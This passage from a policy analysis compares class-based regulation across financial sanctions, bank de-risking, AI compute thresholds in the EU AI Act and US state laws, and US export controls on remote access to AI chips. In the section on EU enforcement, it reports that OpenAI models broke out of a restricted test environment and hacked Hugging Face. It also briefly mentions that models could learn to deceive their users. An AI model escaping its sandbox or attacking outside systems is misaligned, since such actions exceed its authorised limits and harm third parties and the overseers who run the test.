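The economists Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek directly measured losses under a similar American rule, a 2010 cap on leverage in retail currency trading. They compared American traders with European traders, who were not subject to the cap. Trading volume fell by 23 percent, and the losses of traders who had used high leverage fell by 40 percent. Because it has a comparison group, the study is stronger evidence than the brokers' accounts, but it covers a different market and looser caps than Europe's.

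### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

Researchers have also measured the use of a named target, Tornado Cash, after Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 and after Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Public blockchains record deposits and withdrawals, so researchers could count them directly.

In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that transaction volume fell by about 72 percent and stayed low. They saw no sign that users had anticipated the announcement. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reported that daily deposits fell by about 83 percent over a shorter period. Even so, 487 addresses deposited some $63 million in the first eight weeks.

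Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked Tornado Cash on three blockchains until June 2025. Activity fell by more than 90 percent on all three within a month. None of these studies has a control group like the Europeans in the leverage study, but such a sudden fall on separate networks, in the week the sanctions were announced, is hard to attribute to anything else.

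Activity did not rebound in the three months after the delisting. The paper's abstract mentions a limited recovery, but its week-by-week analysis shows none. Naming a target may do damage that removing the name does not repair. However, three months is a short time, and one of the mixer's developers was still awaiting trial, which gave users another reason to stay away.

The two teams disagree about whether Tornado Cash still hid its users well after the sanctions. A mixer hides people better when its pools hold more money from more people. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest eventually held more than it had before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the pools on Ethereum, the main blockchain, lost more than two-thirds of their combined value within 18 months.

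The New York researchers' finding that Tornado Cash remained usable looks more reliable, because the Swiss team's own counts don't fit its account. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each Ethereum pool leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025. The team put the earlier total at more than 200,000 ether and wrote that balances never stopped falling, so a two-thirds loss should have left far less. Both findings could still be partly right, because the largest pool took in about 86 percent of all the ether deposited and so dominates any total.

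On Ethereum, specialised firms called builders choose which transactions go into each block of the ledger, and they cooperated unevenly with the sanctions on Tornado Cash. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions, even though such blocks paid lower fees. After a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began refusing these transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them. The legal clarity apparently changed builders' behaviour more than the original announcement had.

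The severity of a restriction and the chance of being caught probably explain more of the difference in outcomes than whether the rule named anyone. Tornado Cash lost most of its users after Treasury named it, while home buyers carried on under FinCEN's class rule. But Treasury threatened anyone who used Tornado Cash with penalties, and FinCEN only asked title insurers to file a form. The European limits were also a class rule, but they included real prohibitions, and trading fell.

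### Banks that drop whole categories of customer

A gatekeeper can also comply by refusing everyone who might cause trouble, which regulators call de-risking. The border shopkeeper's customers left because of a reporting order, but more often the bank ends the relationship.

The World Bank found in 2015 that about half of the banking authorities it surveyed reported a decline in correspondent relationships. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements counted about 20 percent fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011, although the value of payments had grown. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls on illicit finance. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk. A 2017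 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers.

These figures reflect the combined effect of many rules, fines and business decisions, so none isolates the effect of a class restriction. The harm to customers is better established. The economists Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz studied firms in emerging Europe whose banks had lost correspondent banking relationships as enforcement against financial crime tightened. The firms had done nothing suspicious themselves, but they exported less, replaced only part of the lost sales at home, and employed fewer people.

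Regulators say their rules do not require banks to drop whole classes of customer. In July 2022, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators said that no type of customer carries a uniform level of risk, and that banks are "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. In a 2023 strategy on de-risking, Treasury identified profitability as the main cause. Small money transmitters and charities bring in little revenue, so banks have little reason to spend money checking them. But the rules are still partly responsible, because the cost of those checks helps make these customers unprofitable. Telling banks they may serve a class of customer does not lower that cost. Treasury also recommended more consistent supervision, which could help if banks are overestimating what examiners expect.

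### The missing measure of crime

Researchers have measured the volume of the restricted activity in all these cases, because property records, brokers' accounts and blockchains make it easy to count, but they have measured displacement less well.

| Restriction | Volume | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| US orders on company home purchases | No clear change | Tested: little sign of it |
| EU limits on retail trading | Fell | Regulators reported it but did not measure its full size |
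| US cap on leverage in currency trading | Fell 23 percent | Not established |
| Sanctions on Tornado Cash | Fell 72 to over 90 percent | Barely tested: a tiny rise at one rival mixer |

Nobody measured how much money criminals laundered before and after a restriction. Collin and colleagues came closest, by counting the suspicious activity reports that banks filed in counties under the home-purchase orders. Reports fell by about 3 percent, within the margin of error, and banks file them partly to protect themselves. The Tornado Cash researchers counted addresses without separating thieves from people who wanted privacy, so a 90 percent fall in use could mean that many lawful users left but few of the North Korean hackers Treasury was trying to stop did.

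## Can a regulator define a class of training runs?

Economists can use property records and blockchains to count the purchases and payments that a financial rule covered, but AI training runs leave no such public record. A rule that defines a class of runs by the amount of computation used relies on the developer's own figure, often estimated before the run starts. Lawmakers in Brussels, California, New York and Washington have still written computation thresholds into their rules.

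### The thresholds

Each rule counts the floating-point operations in a training run.

| Rule | Operations | Other tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 | Model generates language, or images or video from text; indicative only | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate models below the line | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
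| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Broad training data and general abilities; heavier duties if revenue exceeded $500 million the year before | Safety and transparency duties; large developers publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | More than 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Safety and reporting duties |
| US outbound-investment rule | More than 10^25, or 10^24 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer is Chinese | Bans certain American investments |
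| US outbound-investment rule | More than 10^23 | Developer is Chinese | Investor notifies the Treasury |

The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will enforce the Act but do not bind developers. The American figures come from *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of compute thresholds by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath.

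Some of these rules are still changing. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mainly describes a delay for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software, along with new prohibitions and enforcement tools, and the 10^25 figure appears to be unchanged. California's statute took effect in January 2026, and the state's Department of Technology must review its definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's statute, with a $500 million revenue test, so the version that takes effect in January 2027 may omit the cost test and the distillation clause. Congress gave the outbound-investment programme a statutory basis in December 2025, so Treasury must write new regulations.

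None of these rules bans training a model. The outbound-investment rule comes closest, but it restricts American investors, so a Chinese developer with other backers can still train any model. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department abandoned in 2025, would have used a 10^26 threshold to control exports of weights. The EU and state rules only impose duties. In Europe these duties also depend on what happens after the run, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trained an enormous model and kept it for its own use could reasonably argue that the Act did not apply.

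The exact figures also have little scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be dangerous. California's first attempt, SB 1047, used the number as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. EU and California lawmakers chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten without explaining why, so the same model can pose a "systemic risk" under EU law and fall outside California's frontier statute.

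### Counting the operations

The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating a run's size and describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer runs 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. The Commission's own worked example puts an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50 percent utilisation. The total is

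26,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 9.998 × 10^25

This run would cross the EU's threshold after about nine days and end within half an hour of crossing California's.

In practice nobody can measure a run that precisely. The Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU line. Utilisation is the least certain term, because an outsider might learn how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran, but only the operator knows how busy they were. If the chips in the example had run at 40 percent utilisation, the total would drop to about 8 × 10^25.

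The second method estimates the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data. For the standard design behind most chatbots, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. The formula works only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and many large models now use only some of their parameters at a time.

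Neither formula specifies which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count every operation that contributed to the model's capabilities before release. That includes the main training run (pretraining), fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100.

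The Commission leaves out safety testing, the generation of publicly downloadable synthetic data, the training of helper models that score a model's answers, and research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That last wording made sense in July 2025, but it is less clear how it applies when an AI system runs the experiments and learns the lessons. Ball and Ramakrishnan had raised a version of this problem earlier the same month, when they asked whether a small model should count as covered if a covered model had invented its architecture.

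When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the Commission's general rule suggests that the lost work does not count, since it contributed nothing. But a developer who multiplies chips by hours will include it.

They concluded that such questions have many possible answers and that US states could easily choose different ones. The EU's answers are sensible enough, and having them in one document is an improvement. California's statute has its own list, which includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer near a threshold could therefore get different compute totals for the same model under the EU and California rules.

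Counting operations is useful because developers have to plan any run that occupies 26,000 chips for three months. The Commission therefore expects a developer to estimate the total before the main run and, if it will exceed 10^25 operations, to notify the Commission within two weeks. A regulator that wanted to stop a run, rather than study the resulting model, would need a criterion like this that it could apply before the run.

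### Fine-tuning and split runs

Companies often continue training models that others developed, for instance by downloading published weights. The Commission treats any changes the original developer makes to a model, or has others make on its behalf, as part of the same model. An unconnected company becomes responsible for a model it modifies only if its changes significantly affect what the model can do or the risks it poses. The Commission's indicator of a significant effect is whether the company used more than a third of the original training compute.

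For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a third is 3.3 × 10^25. So a company could use three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold to alter someone else's model without becoming its provider, provided it knew or could estimate the original figure. If it couldn't, a lower default threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 would apply. The relative test is a poor guide to danger, because removing safeguards by fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. The Commission defends the test on the ground that the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model, which is true. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the test.

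The one-third rule also leaves a gap for split runs. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publishes it, and an unconnected company then adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is about 1.2 × 10^25, but the first company stayed below 10^25 and the second stayed below one-third. On a plain reading, neither has to notify anyone. The gap is modest, and the Commission could close it by designating the model or by deciding that the companies were working together.

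In Europe, a developer cannot stay under a compute threshold by training several models separately and merging them, because the developer must add up the compute behind all the merged weights. The developer can still run hundreds of small models side by side on one task, and the count does not combine their compute.

### Gains that the count misses

The number of operations is a good measure of how much computing a developer did. Regulators want to use it to measure how capable the model is, but several techniques have made it less reliable for that purpose.

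More efficient designs need fewer operations for the same result. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. The leading companies mostly use such savings to build better models, so their newest models will probably stay above the compute threshold. Efficiency matters more for other developers, who can reach last year's abilities without crossing any threshold.

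Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score, causes a different problem. It usually comes after pretraining and does count towards the total in both the EU and California, but it can add a lot of ability for relatively few operations. When lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, people usually assumed that pretraining took about 99 percent of a developer's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers whom Ball and Ramakrishnan cite put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow. Two models with the same total could therefore differ a good deal in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and later stages.

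A count of training compute leaves out capability gained at run time. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before it answers and does better when given more time. This extra computing happens after training, on each question, so the same weights are more capable for a user who can afford more of it. Lawmakers could add run-time compute to the total, but then every popular model would eventually cross the threshold just by being used.

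Distillation may be the biggest gap. A developer that trains a small model on the answers of a large one gets much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. In the EU, the developer must count the compute used to generate those answers if it keeps them private, but not the compute used to train the large model. California's statute does not address distillation, but the version of New York's statute signed in December 2025 does.

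The count will also cover some harmless models, because more ordinary developers will reach any fixed number as chips get cheaper. California added a $100 million cost test to SB 1047 to deal with this, and New York's RAISE Act had one too. The example run above uses about 56 million chip-hours, so it would cost $112 million at $2 an hour and meet the cost test, but at $1.50 it would cost $84 million and fall below it. A cost test keeps small developers out of the class, but a run of the same size can also leave the class because rental prices fell.

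Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold and release worse models as a result. This seems unlikely among leading developers, because falling behind would hurt them far more than filing a safety plan. It might be a serious problem if the threshold triggered a ban.

### Covering the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this with their $1 billion spending test. They compare AI with medicine and banking. It makes sense to approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later. A bank's products can go wrong overnight if the bank does, so regulators supervise the bank. AI companies look more like banks because they keep changing their models after release and have to keep defending them against new attacks.

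Risks can also come from combining models. In one example, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Neither would worry a regulator who tested it alone, but someone inside the company could connect them.

If a rule covers the developer, the regulator also doesn't have to decide what counts as a new model. Companies constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a duty to report on each "new" one is likely to cause disputes about which changes matter. A covered developer could instead report at fixed intervals on whatever it was training, storing or running, and in between whenever it made a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

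They are equally sceptical of regulating uses. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice, and they may be the ones it deceives. Legislators would also have to predict what people will do with general-purpose systems, and businesses with no expertise in AI would have to carry out the assessments.

A company could try to avoid such a rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these to work well here because there are so few companies to watch. They are probably right about American developers, but export officials have found it much harder to trace the owners of foreign firms that hide their ownership.

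A harder objection to answer is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think the leading developers would still need special rules, but strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

Spending is also a proxy. A developer with cheaper engineers, cheaper electricity or a better algorithm gets more for each billion it spends. The sample definition also covers work on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", wording that would invite legal disputes. But spending covers some things that the Commission's count leaves out, such as exploratory research and the cost of building a model that the developer later distils. It is also a better measure than revenue for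 a well-funded laboratory with no products.

California already combines a training-compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A developer enters the class by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it takes on heavier duties if its revenue is above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan regarded this sort of mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

Their proposal works best for duties such as audits and disclosure, which apply to a company continuously. It helps much less with restrictions, because a regulator that has identified the developers must still define what they may not do. A ban on training models above a certain size would raise the same counting problems again.

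### Triggers based on what a model can do

The most direct criterion would be the dangerous ability itself. A rule could cover any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, regardless of who built it or how much compute they used. It would include distilled models, efficient designs and models that perform better when given more time to reason, and it would exempt large models that pose no danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

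Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Abilities also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a developer could not know at the start whether its run was in the class. The law would also discourage testing, because a developer that never tests for a dangerous ability never finds out that the law applies to it.

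The EU has a partial solution. Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its abilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that they do. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, so it gains nothing by not testing. It must also follow the rules while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make a capable model safe, since the Commission regards safeguards as part of complying with the Act. A developer whose rebuttal succeeds must go back to the Commission if the facts change.

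The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to any fixed level of ability, so a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations should be easier to remove from the class as others overtake it. This reduces the over-inclusion that comes with cheaper computing. But a model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not decline when a better model comes out.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists. The Act lists criteria for this, and the Commission has suggested that a model's autonomy and its ability to use other software could be decisive. The power exists for cases such as a small reasoning model that works as an agent. Starting six months after the designation, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

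The EU AI Act combines a class rule with a power to name specific models, and it is about as good a hybrid as anyone has written. Its criterion is easy for developers to apply in advance and covers the models most likely to matter. Developers can present evidence to exempt harmless models, and the Commission can name models that the criterion misses. The Act's success here depends on the Commission using that power.

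### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model below the threshold, accepted a rebuttal or fined a developer of general-purpose models. In February, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* on an internal document showing that the Commission had moved the criteria for designation down its list of priorities for the year. Designation is meant to catch small but capable models, so for now the Act relies mostly on the compute threshold.

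The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In a note on its powers, the Commission described technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and said that most of the relevant companies had signed its voluntary code of practice.

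The first formal requests for information went out in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and the training-data summaries they had not published. Developers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about safety and security. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and whether they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

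One of those incidents showed the limits of a rule tied to the market. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act on the breach, according to a summary of New York Times reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A rule that directly covered training runs or developers would not have had this problem.

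The Commission's AI safety unit had only about 40 people at the time. In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including reported compute use and test results.

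## Can access to computing power be restricted by class?

An outsider can't easily check how many operations went into a training run, but the chips are easier to trace because they are in buildings with owners and electricity bills. A government can therefore try to restrict who uses the chips instead of what they train. The US remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 does this for companies headquartered in China and other restricted places, even if the chips stay in Malaysia or Norway.

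### How renting got around the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese company could no longer buy them for its own data centre in Singapore, but it seemed free to rent time on chips that a Singaporean company had bought.

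According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled to China, but a company that can legally rent access to chips has little reason to smuggle them.

The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions. Close allies could buy fairly freely, while most other countries, including Switzerland, faced caps. A customer in one of those countries could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, which the White House equated to about 1,700 advanced chips. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of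 closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not models whose weights are published for anyone to download.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply two days later, and nobody ever enforced them. The formal rescission came 18 months after the announcement, in the same document as the remote-access rule.

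The Diffusion Rule put most of the world in the restricted class, so a Swiss hospital's chips would have counted towards a cap even though nobody suspected the hospital of working for China. The new rule doesn't restrict the hospital, but this requires somebody to find out who is using the chips.

### Where the line falls

The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies to the combined rating of all the chips a data centre makes available to restricted companies. A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

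| Chips rented to Chinese companies | TPP | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s at one site | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 H100s at one site | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 to each of two unrelated companies at one site | 12,665,600 together | Unclear |
| 700 to one company from each of five unconnected operators | 11,082,400 per operator | Apparently not |

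Sites count as linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate together, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An ordinary internet connection between two buildings is presumably not enough, but a cloud provider that moves customers' jobs between buildings would have to count those buildings together.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) found no clear answer on whether an operator must add up the chips it rents to separate restricted customers. The trigger refers to "companies" in the plural, which favours a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which would make little sense if the chips rented to all restricted customers were counted together.

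The last row of the table shows a bigger gap. The rule counts the capacity a data centre provides, not the capacity a customer has. A Chinese developer renting from five unconnected operators could have 3,500 H100s, more than four times the threshold, without any operator crossing it. The developer could not easily train one large model across all five, because training works best when the chips are close together and exchange data quickly, but it could run five experiments at once or answer customers' questions from all of them.

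Because TPP measures speed, the rule also sets no limit on how long a customer may use the chips. A Chinese developer that rented 757 H100s and kept them at 50 percent of their peak speed would finish a run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about ten months. A run of 10^26 operations would take eight and a half years, and the model would be obsolete by then. So the rule slows a small tenant enough to make training the largest models impractical, but it does not define a class of forbidden training runs.

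An operator can work out the total from its inventory and contracts, whereas counting operations requires knowing how busy the chips are and which steps of training to include. However, as chips improve, it will take fewer of them to exceed the threshold. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, already exceed it, and four racks of the next generation are enough.

### Which customers count

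Law firms' summaries of the rule describe the restricted class differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any entity "located in" a restricted country or owned or controlled by someone there. The National Law Review and most other summaries limit the class to companies that are headquartered in such a country or whose ultimate parent is.

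The narrower version is the correct reading of the licence trigger, section 744.24(a)(1), which National Law Review quotes. The wider wording seems to come from a note to that section on what sellers must investigate. The difference matters in ordinary cases:

- A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is in the class, because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.
- The Shanghai office of an American carmaker is not, although it is located in China.
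- A Singapore start-up in which Chinese investors hold 30 percent is probably not, but the data centre is still supposed to find out about the investors.

The note refers to "direct or indirect ownership or control", and BIS says in the rule's introduction that it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight therefore suspects, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that BIS will read "ultimate parent" to include a company that controls another without owning most of it. A careful operator would treat a controlling 30 percent stake as a reason to ask BIS before renting out a large cluster.

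Unlike the suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies, this class does not start from a list of names, so a Chinese company formed tomorrow would be in it from the first day. Katten counts 24 countries in the class besides Macau, among them Lebanon, Iraq and Cambodia, so it includes both a Lebanese hospital group and a Chinese military contractor. The threshold is the main protection for customers like the hospital group, because few hospitals rent 758 H100s.

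The class also covers computing power provided "for" restricted companies through someone else. In the introduction to the rule, BIS gives three examples of customers outside the restricted countries that would trigger it: those that train AI models for a restricted company, take part in training them, or provide models to such a company. (The rule calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) Covering the first two stops a Chinese developer from hiring a Thai company to do its training. The third case is much more common. A French firm that rents 2,000 chips in Norway and sells access to its chatbot worldwide may well have a few Chinese business customers. The data center operator would have to decide whether to count all 2,000 chips or only the fraction that serves those customers.

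### What sellers and operators must find out

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a restricted kind of data centre. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. The new rule also requires the seller to obtain information about how the foreign data centre screens its own customers and to be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

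FinCEN's mixing proposal left exchanges to guess who was behind a transaction. BIS has instead made it risky for data centres not to know who their customers are, which gives them a strong reason to ask. The burden falls partly on customers who have nothing to hide but can't easily prove it, such as a small reseller whose own customers value confidentiality. Katten warns lenders that "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country. Banks facing similar duties dropped whole categories of customer, and data centres could do the same.

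The duty continues after the sale. If an operator buys chips to serve Thai banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original export. WilmerHale says American companies running data centres abroad get no exception. Anyone who ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement in a notice. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the notice as detailed and subject to record-keeping.

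Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover computing power rented from an American data centre. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Malaysia could in principle look for one in the United States, where the government could at least inspect it more easily.

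### The exception for recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else. A company relying on the exemption must report the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it performed.

The exception covers a Chinese online shop that recommends shoes to shoppers in Brazil. But the chips used to rank shoes can also be used to train a chatbot, so the exception depends on what the operator's customer does with them. The operator can see that a customer is using 2,000 chips, but it may have promised not to look at the customer's software. BIS tried to keep the exception narrow by excluding any system that generates text, images or software, or that incorporates a model that does. A shop that uses a language model to write product descriptions for its recommendations would therefore lose the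 exception.

Katten also noticed an inconsistency in the rule. According to its introduction, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, while the operative text exempts them. The operative text normally prevails in such conflicts, but Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Where the class rule names names

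An operator that already provides a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS did not define "significant volume", though it probably meant the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS reviews applications case by case and has not promised to decide any before the deadline.

An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That would probably mean action against the operator itself, through either the Entity List or an is-informed letter. BIS can send such a letter without showing that anyone has crossed the threshold. So if the Chinese developer in the table stays under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of five operators, BIS can still write to the companies supplying them. Letters to specific companies therefore back up a class-based rule that a customer could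 avoid by splitting its rentals.

The same document also names countries. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has American headquarters and the seller files monthly reports. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with prohibited users. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

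The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combines a class-based rule with a list of approved names for the United Arab Emirates. Chips going there need a licence unless the US government has approved the recipient in advance. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reported in July that the Emirati government and certain companies could receive chips without a licence. A list of approved names is easier to keep accurate than a blacklist, because an approved company gains nothing by changing its name.

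### Does the Commerce Department have the power?

Export law traditionally covers things that cross borders. BIS had advised cloud providers that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale, which quotes that guidance, calls the new rule a significant exception to it and doubts whether Congress has authorised every part of the rule.

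Commerce itself seemed to doubt its authority over remote access through cloud services, since it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to such access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. A challenger could ask why Commerce wanted a new power if it already had one. Its support for the bill is suggestive but not conclusive, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have.

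BIS can reasonably answer that the new data-centre control regulates the chips, not the service. Its regulations have long defined a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user there, and an operator that switches its chips from serving Thai banks to serving a Chinese developer has arguably changed both. The argument is weaker if, as the earlier cloud guidance implied, the developer never legally becomes a "user" of the chips.

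In the introduction to the rule, the bureau also claims that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered some renting. This claim is harder to defend. On this reading, an exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its computing power. The bureau encourages companies that broke the restriction to report themselves.

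The 50 percent test and the 12,000,000 TPP line can lead to opposite results. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 3,000 to a Chinese developer, the 2023 restriction does not apply because the developer has only 30 percent of the chips, but the new restriction does because 3,000 is far above the line of about 758 chips. If a small data centre rents the developer 400 of its 600 H100s, the new restriction does not apply, but under BIS's reading the 2023 restriction has applied since November of that year.

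Few operators would have guessed this from the text, which, according to National Law Review, did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had also issued guidance at the end of May confirming that the 2023 requirement was still in force, but telling bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop if they otherwise complied with the rules. American agencies generally cannot punish a company under an interpretation it had no fair way of knowing, so companies could challenge penalties for renting before November 2026.

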